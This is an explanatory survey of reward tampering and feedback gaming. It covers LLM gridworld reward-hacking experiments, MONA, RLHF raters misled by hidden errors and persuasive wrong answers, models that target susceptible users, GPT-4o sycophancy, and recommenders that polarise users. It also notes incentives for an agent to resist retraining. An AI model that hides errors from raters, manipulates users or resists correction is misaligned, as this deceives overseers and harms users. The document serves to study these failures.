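Three of the models had an observed reward well above their hidden score, which suggests that they spent time in the bucket cell. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had the lowest observed reward and the highest hidden score, but none of the models watered the tomatoes well. Çağatan and Zhao inferred from the 2017 paper that the highest possible scores were about 55 observed and 15 hidden. Episodes in that paper ran for up to 100 steps, so the real limits for 50 steps may be lower.

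The figures show that the models' behaviour earned undeserved reward, but they are weak evidence that any model was trying to earn it. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, but a model that doesn't know it is supposed to water tomatoes, or that it is being scored, may walk into a bucket for many reasons.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether missing instructions explained such gaps by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal in a different gridworld, a boat race in which an agent can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The model's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without any instructions. The researchers conclude that the missing goal isn't the main cause, although supplying it made a large difference. They didn't run the same check in the tomato gridworld.

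A good hidden score can also be misleading, as the off-switch gridworld results show. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, which rewards agents for not disabling the switch, while its observed reward was −1.64. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the switch stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

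Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on observed reward. They left out the tomato task but included the boat race and a gridworld with a supervisor who is present half the time. In the gridworld, an agent that steps on a certain tile on the short route to the goal loses 30 points of observed reward if the supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no comparable gap between them. After training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 in the supervisor gridworld, and about 22 and close to 0 in the boat race.

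This is better evidence about the effect of reward, because the gap appeared as the models learned from reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to a lack of exploration. The models quickly found a way to earn reward, and training reinforced it before they had tried the intended one. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Giving the models a longer history, or finer feedback on individual steps, didn't prevent it either.

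### The noisy television and the dark room

Designers sometimes reward an agent for curiosity, so that it will explore even when the task gives it no reward for a long time. A simple way is to reward it whenever its next observation differs from what it predicted. Such an agent gets no reward from a delusion box whose output it can predict, but a television showing random static can keep it watching forever. If each new frame is a coin toss between black and white, the agent will be wrong about half the time however long it watches, so it will keep earning rewards that it can't get from a corridor it has already learned to predict.

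Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has the same weakness. In their model every possible world is a deterministic program, so each frame of static counts as information about which program is running. One coin toss can rule out half of the remaining programs, so the agent appears to be learning at a steady rate. Damaging its own camera to produce static would serve its goal just as well, provided the damage was random and the agent couldn't predict the result.

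One approach is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. An agent that mispredicts half of the static today and half of it tomorrow has not improved, so it gets no reward. If its error rate in a new maze falls from 50% to 10%, it earns reward while it learns and then has a reason to move on. This approach requires a reliable measure of improvement, and a difficult subject in which progress is slow at first can look the same as noise. An agent that could erase what it had learned could also earn the same reward again by relearning it.

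Another reply is to let the agent consider that some events may be random. Once it is confident that the screen shows fair coin tosses, another toss barely changes its beliefs, so a reward for changes in belief would be close to zero. Designers could also have the agent ignore anything its actions don't affect. It would then ignore a television across the room, but not one it controls with a remote, because every press would bring up a new random picture.

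An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise seems to have the opposite problem. It could go into a dark, silent room and stay there, because it would predict every observation correctly. The prediction-seeking agent with a delusion box does something similar when it uses the box to make its own observations predictable.

Some neuroscientists hold that animals act to minimise surprise. A standard objection is that such animals would stay in a dark room, and real animals don't. The usual answer is that surprise depends on expectations, and an animal expects to be warm and fed. A common measure of the surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p. If an animal's built-in expectations give a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, being fed has a surprise of about 0.15 and being hungry about 3.3, so staying in a dark room without food would soon lead to high surprise.

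This works only if the expectations stay fixed. An animal that learned from experience to expect hunger would no longer find it surprising. But fixed expectations about food and warmth play the same role as a reward function and have the same weakness, because an agent could meet them by making its sensors indicate that it had eaten. Another answer is that a dark room won't stay safe forever, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will accept some surprise now to avoid more later. Whether it does depends on how dangerous the world is and how long the room would stay safe.

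### Scoring the agent's model of the world

Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent first infers a model of the world from its interactions, and then computes utility from the model. A robot that has covered its lens with a photograph of a tidy room remembers doing so. Its model therefore includes a messy room and a covered lens, and it computes utility from the messy room. When the robot plans, it can predict that the photograph would change its observations without tidying the room.

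The designers have to write this utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can only describe a tidy room and hope the description matches the right part of whatever model the agent learns.

Hibbard's proposal also requires an accurate model. He replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about random mistakes, but an agent that searches many plans for the one with the highest predicted utility will tend to find plans its model overrates. If the agent compares a hundred ways of dealing with a dirty room, overrating just one could be enough to make the agent choose it.

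Everitt and colleagues analyse a version in which the reward function receives the agent's belief state. This can go wrong if the model changes how it represents its beliefs. Suppose a robot's belief state lists the probability that a room is tidy, then the probability that it is messy. If the robot is 90% sure the room is tidy, its belief state is (0.9, 0.1). If further training reversed the order, the same belief would become (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that still used the first number would give a tidy room a low score.

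An agent that takes future changes to its model into account when it plans may have an incentive to preserve its present model, which could lead it to resist further training. It could also make sure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function. An agent that plans as if its model would stay the same has no incentive to influence later versions of the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Agents can treat changes to their reward function in the same two ways when they plan.

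Even a stable model leaves two problems. The reward function has to interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent can gain reward by reaching states that the function misinterprets. The beliefs also have to contain the information that the reward should depend on. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its lens, so tracking the real diamonds helps a model predict future observations. If nothing could ever clear the lens, the real diamonds would not affect any later observation, and a model trained only to predict observations could drop them from its beliefs.

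### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function could instead receive everything the agent has observed and done. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, such a function can in principle solve the problem by giving reward only as long as the agent's history matches that policy. In the example with fake diamonds, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks right and then stops, but not one that turns aside to visit the special tiles, whatever its camera shows.

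As Everitt and colleagues point out, designers who knew the right policy in such detail could simply program the agent to follow it. They need a reward function that recognises a finished task and leaves the agent to find a good way of doing it, but such a function is difficult to design when the agent can influence the evidence. A full history contains at least as much information as a belief state, since the agent derives its beliefs from it, but a belief state is shorter and may be easier to use. Basing rewards on either one doesn't prevent the agent from replacing the reward function, after which the original function no longer affects the reward it receives.

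Giving the agent more than one source of information can also help. Leike and colleagues mention systems that learn about the reward in one state from information they receive in another. An agent with a report on the tomatoes from outside the bucket could compare it with the view from inside and discard the false one. This works only if the agent can't corrupt all the sources in the same way.

### Approval that comes before the results

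Tampering with a sensor often takes several steps, and only the later ones earn reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", that removes the incentive for such plans. An overseer judges each action by how good it seems in the long run, and the agent learns from this approval over a short horizon of h steps. With h = 1, training adjusts each action using only the approval for that action, regardless of what happens later.

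*MONA* tests the method in a small gridworld where a camera watches the agent. If the agent puts a box in front of the camera, it can score twice. Suppose an honest delivery is worth 1 and scoring twice is worth 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives credit to every action that led to the 2, including the early moves that put the box in place. Under MONA, those moves earn only the score the overseer gives them in advance. An overseer who sees no point in pushing a box towards the camera will score those moves low, and the agent will learn to make the honest delivery. The overseer doesn't have to understand the trick, as long as they don't mistake its early steps for good work. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah summarise the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that people can predict.

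*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data released with the original experiment. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

An ideal overseer is rarely available, so Heath replaced it with one that learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the camera trick, and the difference between them served as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low success rate to too little training, since these were small pilots with at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million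 in the original. An agent that has hardly learned the task has also had little chance to learn the trick, so the absence of tampering doesn't show that the learned overseer was safe.

The method also depends on what approval is based on. If overseers start to approve of pushing boxes towards the camera because earlier episodes that began this way ended with high scores, their approval rewards the agent for steps that lead to tampering. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. They expect safety to decline as approval depends more on results, and when it depends on them entirely, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

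A short horizon doesn't protect against tampering that brings immediate reward, as when the ordinary approval agents in REALab picked up a block within reach. Like decoupled approval, MONA needs an overseer whose judgement the agent can't corrupt, and a person is often harder to secure than a camera. For example, human raters who watched a simulated robot hand through a camera approved when it only seemed to grasp an object.

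## Misleading the people who give feedback

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of its attempts looked better. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

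### What earned the robot hand its reward

Nobody rewarded the hand for grasping as such. As Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent's reward is whatever the reward model outputs. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to two clips, its predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

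exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Suppose people prefer a fake grasp to a visible miss 73% of the time. The reward model fits their choices best if it gives the fake grasp a total reward 1 higher than the miss, since e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. The reward model's inputs are the agent's own observations and actions, so they may include information that the video leaves out. But the model learns to predict what people choose, so knowing more about where the hand was would only help it reproduce their mistake.

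An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and some of its movements will put the hand in front of the object. People preferred clips of those movements, so the reward model scored similar ones higher, and training made them more common. The agent didn't need to intend to deceive anyone, and the resulting policy need not represent the people watching or what they believe.

### Feedback as a target

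The reward model and the agent learn at the same time, with feedback throughout training, so that people can correct unwanted behaviour when it appears. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the feedback at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies.

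The drawback is that the agent's behaviour now affects the feedback that will determine its later rewards. Influencing this feedback inappropriately is called feedback tampering. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum reward. In another hypothetical case, an agent has to ask a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user types it correctly, so it gets the most reward by telling the user the password.

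An agent that plans with its current reward function and ignores later changes to it has no reason to mislead the people who give feedback, but it also can't prepare for corrections it expects. Alternatively, designers can let the agent plan for what it will learn, and design the learning process so that the agent can't steer it.

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines what it means for an agent to steer its own learning. In its example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to be. The answer fixes the child's reward function. Being a banker is the easier goal, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1.

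A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it should expect to learn, averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor". By asking their mother, the child gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. The child learns nothing from the answer, because choosing whom to ask already determined their goal.

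The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because asking her then brings 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father brings 1. Yet asking the father is better under either function alone, bringing 10 rather than 9 under the banker function and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function.

A process is unriggable if this expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. The parents example would be unriggable if each parent were equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent, because each career would then have a probability of one half whichever parent the child asked. But an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions, so that it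 is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

An uninfluenceable process rules this out as well. In such a process, facts about the world determine the right reward function, and the agent's experience matters only as evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a possible world and h for everything the agent has seen and done, then

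P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The child's learning is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If they can disagree, the answer in some worlds depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a gridworld version of this problem. Money is one step from the start in one direction, a stethoscope is one step in the other, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives each reward function a weight of one half. The true reward in the table is based on the mother's answer, which the experimenters chose as correct. The last column is for an agent that optimises for the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asks her.

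| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Reward it counts | True reward | True reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
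| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent can predict that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it doesn't ask. It keeps its weight of one half on the banker function and values taking the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. In the second row, it walks to the mother and back to hear an answer it already knows, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer.

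It is hard to meet these definitions and still let people correct the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designers would have to define many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Treating feedback as evidence

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to have the agent infer the intended reward function directly. The agent treats that function as a fixed, unknown fact, and a person's feedback as evidence about it. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and that the owner states their wish correctly 90% of the time. If the owner says "rocks", the robot becomes 90% sure that the owner wants rocks. If the robot had bribed the owner to say "rocks", it would know the owner would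 have said so either way, so it would stay at 50% and gain nothing from the bribe.

This depends on a rule for how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible reward function. If the rule ignored bribes, a worthless answer would make the robot 90% sure. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn the rule from data, because it never observes the intended reward. The designers have to write it. They could assume that people pursue what they want more or less rationally, but this may not hold for people the agent has manipulated. A wrong rule can also lead the agent to dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative.

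The other way is to use the feedback that people would have given if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise whatever someone will write there in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. If it has to maximise what someone wrote an hour ago, it can't affect what was written. The third instruction refers to what someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on, and the agent can't affect that either. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but it wouldn't learn from this what the person would otherwise have written.

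In the gridworld with a modifiable reward function, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that, under this policy, the user would have set the function to reward diamonds. It then collects diamonds, however the actual function changes. This method doesn't require the designers to write a rule for interpreting feedback, but it does require the agent to predict events that never took place. Everitt and colleagues think the agent can learn to do this if people would respond the same way in the real and hypothetical situations.

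The weakness is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose an owner sees their cleaning robot frighten the cat and tells it to keep away. If the robot had followed a safe policy of standing still, it would not have frightened the cat and the owner would not have complained, so it has no reason to obey. As a safeguard for both methods, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process itself when it plans. People could then replace a process that had gone wrong without the agent resisting.

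When developers train language models on human feedback, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than either of these methods. RLHF developed from the method that trained the robot hand, and it takes people's choices as a direct guide to what is good.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF produces when raters can't see everything the agent does. In their model, a rater forms a belief about what happened from partial observations and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it learns a reward function that scores behaviour by how good it looks to them.

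The gap between how good behaviour looks and how good it is has two parts:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

Suppose none of the truly best policies looks best to the rater. A policy that looks best then has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than a truly best one. The rater's average overestimate of it must therefore be larger, the average underestimate smaller, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation", because the agent gains by making the rater think too well of it. They call the second "overjustification", in which the agent gives up some true value so that the rater won't think too badly of it. Their theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

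In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −6, and no attempt 0. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent hid errors. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A rater who thinks an empty log has a 25% chance of being a hidden failure values it at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5.

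| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, leaves errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Installs, hides errors | 0 | 2.25 |
| Doesn't try to install | 0 | −1.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors. The rater sees a success worth 6 half the time and an empty log worth −1.5 the other half, for an average of 2.25.

A more suspicious rater would prevent this. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better than leaving them visible only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below two thirds. But too much suspicion can lead the agent to act when it shouldn't. Suppose the installation succeeds only 30% of the time, so that the best choice is not to try, which has a true value of 0. Not trying leaves an empty log, and a rater who thinks an empty log means a hidden failure 90% of the time values it at −5.4. Installing with visible errors is worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7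 × 4 = −1, so the agent will make the attempt even though it will probably fail.

In their second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed messages, which the rater finds tiresome to read. If a success is worth 6 to the rater without the messages and 5 with them, the agent should leave them off. But if the rater thinks an empty log is as likely to mean no attempt as a success, they value it at only 3, so the agent turns the messages on. If the rater were instead almost certain that an empty log meant success, the agent could get nearly full credit without installing anything.

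A rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would estimate the average value correctly. If they knew that the agent in the table always hid its errors, they would treat every empty log as a failure, and their estimate would be ½ × 6 + ½ × (−6) = 0, the true value. Real raters don't know the agent's policy, and it changes during training.

Lang and colleagues tested whether the training algorithm could correct for what raters can't see, using simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. An algorithm that knew exactly what the rater believed found the best policy in three cases, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the policy it chose still hid errors. A success looked the same in the log with or without the hiding command, so the rater's choices couldn't show how much they valued each kind of success separately. A reward function that greatly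 overvalued successes with hidden errors would have fitted the same choices.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Raters can also miss things that are in front of them if they don't have time to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

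In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

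The researchers trained the models using substitutes for the raters' own judgements. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on users' choices between chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public website. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

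| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

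Wen and colleagues checked whether the raters had become careless. On the reading task, raters used the full three minutes for both models. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual raters made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

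The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. One of its arguments included made-up economic statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote.

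The programming result follows partly from the design, since rewarding a model for passing two easy tests teaches it to pass easy tests. But the design didn't guarantee that the programs would also pass tests that raters made up later. The reading results are stronger evidence about ordinary practice, because choices like those on Chatbot Arena are a common source of feedback. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters worked under tight time limits, so the experiment doesn't show how often larger models mislead people who have hours to check.

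As with the robot hand, these results could arise without any intention to mislead. The researchers also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programming model. The detector may have failed because the programming model had no hidden knowledge of its errors, but the experiment can't establish this.

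### Singling out susceptible users

Companies can also train models on users' reactions. Users aren't trained to evaluate answers, and some are easier to influence than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation or deception.

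In one experiment, only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Even so small a minority can be enough for a model to learn manipulation. Suppose an honest reply gets an average rating of 0.6 from everyone, while a manipulative one gets 0.9 from susceptible users and 0.1 from the rest. Manipulating everyone would give an average of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116. Manipulating only the susceptible users gives 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606. This is just 0.006 above the average for honest replies, which a developer would hardly notice, but in each conversation with a susceptible user the manipulative reply is rated 0.3 higher than the honest one.

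Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the researchers decided in advance who would reward manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how common they are among real users.

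### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that the users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

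OpenAI's tests before release hadn't caught this. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

It is hard to say whether this was gaming or tampering. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan and the model praises it. If the user knows the plan is weak but enjoys the praise, a thumbs-up accurately reflects that they liked the reply, but it is a poor measure of good advice, and the model has gamed it. If the user believes the praise, they may give a thumbs-up because they now think the advice was sound. The reply has then changed the judgement that the rating depends on, much as the robot hand changed what its judges thought they saw.

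A flattering reply can win approval both by pleasing users and by changing their opinion of their plans. Suppose 50% of users approve of an honest reply and 70% approve of a flattering one, but only 60% would approve of the flattering one if it left their opinion of the plan unchanged. Half of the 20-point gain then comes from the pleasure of being praised and half from the changed opinion. The model therefore has an instrumental control incentive to influence what users believe about their plans, even if nobody trained it to persuade.

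Gaming alone is enough for OpenAI's explanation, since users who already preferred agreeable replies would have given the same ratings. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two effects, and counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down can't. One could ask people outside the conversation to rate the same replies. They wouldn't enjoy praise for someone else's plan, but a persuasive case for a bad plan could still convince them, as the trained models' arguments convinced the raters in Wen and colleagues' study.

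## Changing what people want

An agent can also change what a person wants. Someone who believes praise for a weak business plan may discover the mistake when the business fails, but a person whose wants have changed may have no mistake to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied.

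If the assistant had told Alice that burgers were good for her heart, her satisfaction would rest on a false belief, and she would object once she learned the truth. But if she now cares less about her health than she used to, her high rating is right by her new standard, though not by her old one. Seeing the true state of the task doesn't settle the intended reward in that case, because the designers could know everything about her meals and still not know which standard to use.

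Whether this counts as reward tampering depends on what computes the reward. If the reward is Alice's rating, she is part of the reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that when a recommender is rewarded for clicks, the user is part of the environment instead. A click earns the same reward before and after the user's interests change, so the reward function is intact. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to get more reward later. Some remedies for reward tampering don't apply to user tampering, because they assume that whatever the agent might tamper with carries no information about how the world works. But a user's interests affect what they click on, and a recommender has to learn from clicks to be useful.

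### Making users easier to predict

Suppose a recommender predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half of its users and 60% accuracy for the other half. Its average accuracy is 75%. If the second group leaves, the average rises to 90%, although no prediction has improved.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change their own data. For example, a recommender can change who uses the service or what existing users like. Some of these changes are welcome. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent them, which also makes collisions rarer in its own data.

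Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to act on it more often than chance. A recommender that learns only to predict the next click gets no credit for how today's article affects tomorrow's users, so the incentive to change those users exists but is hidden. The researchers asked whether a different training procedure could reveal the incentive even if the performance measure stayed the same.

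One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's current reward by 0.5 and lowers its next reward by 1. The designers want the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperation is the warning sign, because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later situation. A recommender would do the same if it showed people articles they disliked in order to change their tastes.

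Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Between selections, the agents still learned only from present reward, but with large populations they often learned to cooperate.

The rewards in the table explain why. Each agent's policy is a single number, the probability q that it defects. If its last two moves both came from this policy, its expected reward is

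(1 − q) − 0.5 × (1 − q) − 0.5 = −q/2.

An agent that always defects averages a reward of −0.5, while one that defects a fifth of the time averages −0.1. Learning within each agent raises q, the probability of defecting, because each defection earns more than cooperating would at that step, but selection between agents favours a low q, because an agent that has been cooperating is in a better position when the agents are compared.

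This also happened when selection took place after every step, so it doesn't require the outer loop of selection to look further ahead than the agents do. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time and is collecting the benefit. To test this, they ran Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees 0 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting, so cooperation can look as good as defection. The agent learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had given the agent a made-up memory of defecting and fixed its starting state, and without that kind of start it always learned to defect.

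The same contrast appeared in supervised learning. A program has to guess two numbers that are zero on average, and its loss is the squared error, so it should guess zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying in the next round. If the second number's variance is 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's loss and removes 1 from the next round's. Ordinary training produced guesses near zero, while population-based training often produced guesses above 0.5 for the first number.

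A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its sacrifice. This brought the results of both tests back close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and frequent selection.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation's rules guarantee some drift under any recommender, so the relevant result is the increase under population-based training.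 This increase appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Context swapping didn't help here, probably because the copies of the service developed different audiences, and what suited one didn't suit another.

The performance measure was the same with and without the outer loop, so a designer who checked only that measure would have missed the change. Selection by people may matter too. A company that tests several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is also selecting on results that reflect any change in its users.

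### Simulated recommenders that shift opinions

Unlike Krueger and colleagues' recommenders, reinforcement learning recommenders are supposed to look ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested what one would do if showing people the other side's politics hardened their views. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 per click. A "strong left" user starts with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three sources. Each right-wing post multiplies this user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that is above 1 on average. Left-wing posts likewise make right-wing users more likely, on average, to click on right-wing posts. No click probability can exceed 0.75.

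The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't harden centrists' views, so it showed them what they liked.

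Suppose the strong-left user clicks a left-wing post with probability 0.4, and each right-wing post they see raises that probability by 8%. Showing them 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Showing them eight right-wing posts first would get only 0.8 clicks on average, but would raise the probability to about 0.74. The next 22 left-wing posts would then get about 16 clicks, for a total of about 17.

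Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommends at random for ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It received about as much reward as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a safer one was available at similar reward. The result also suggests that deliberate polarisation gained little in this simulation. However, the comparison is imperfect because about a third of the simple rule's random posts come from the opposing side and accidentally harden the user's views.

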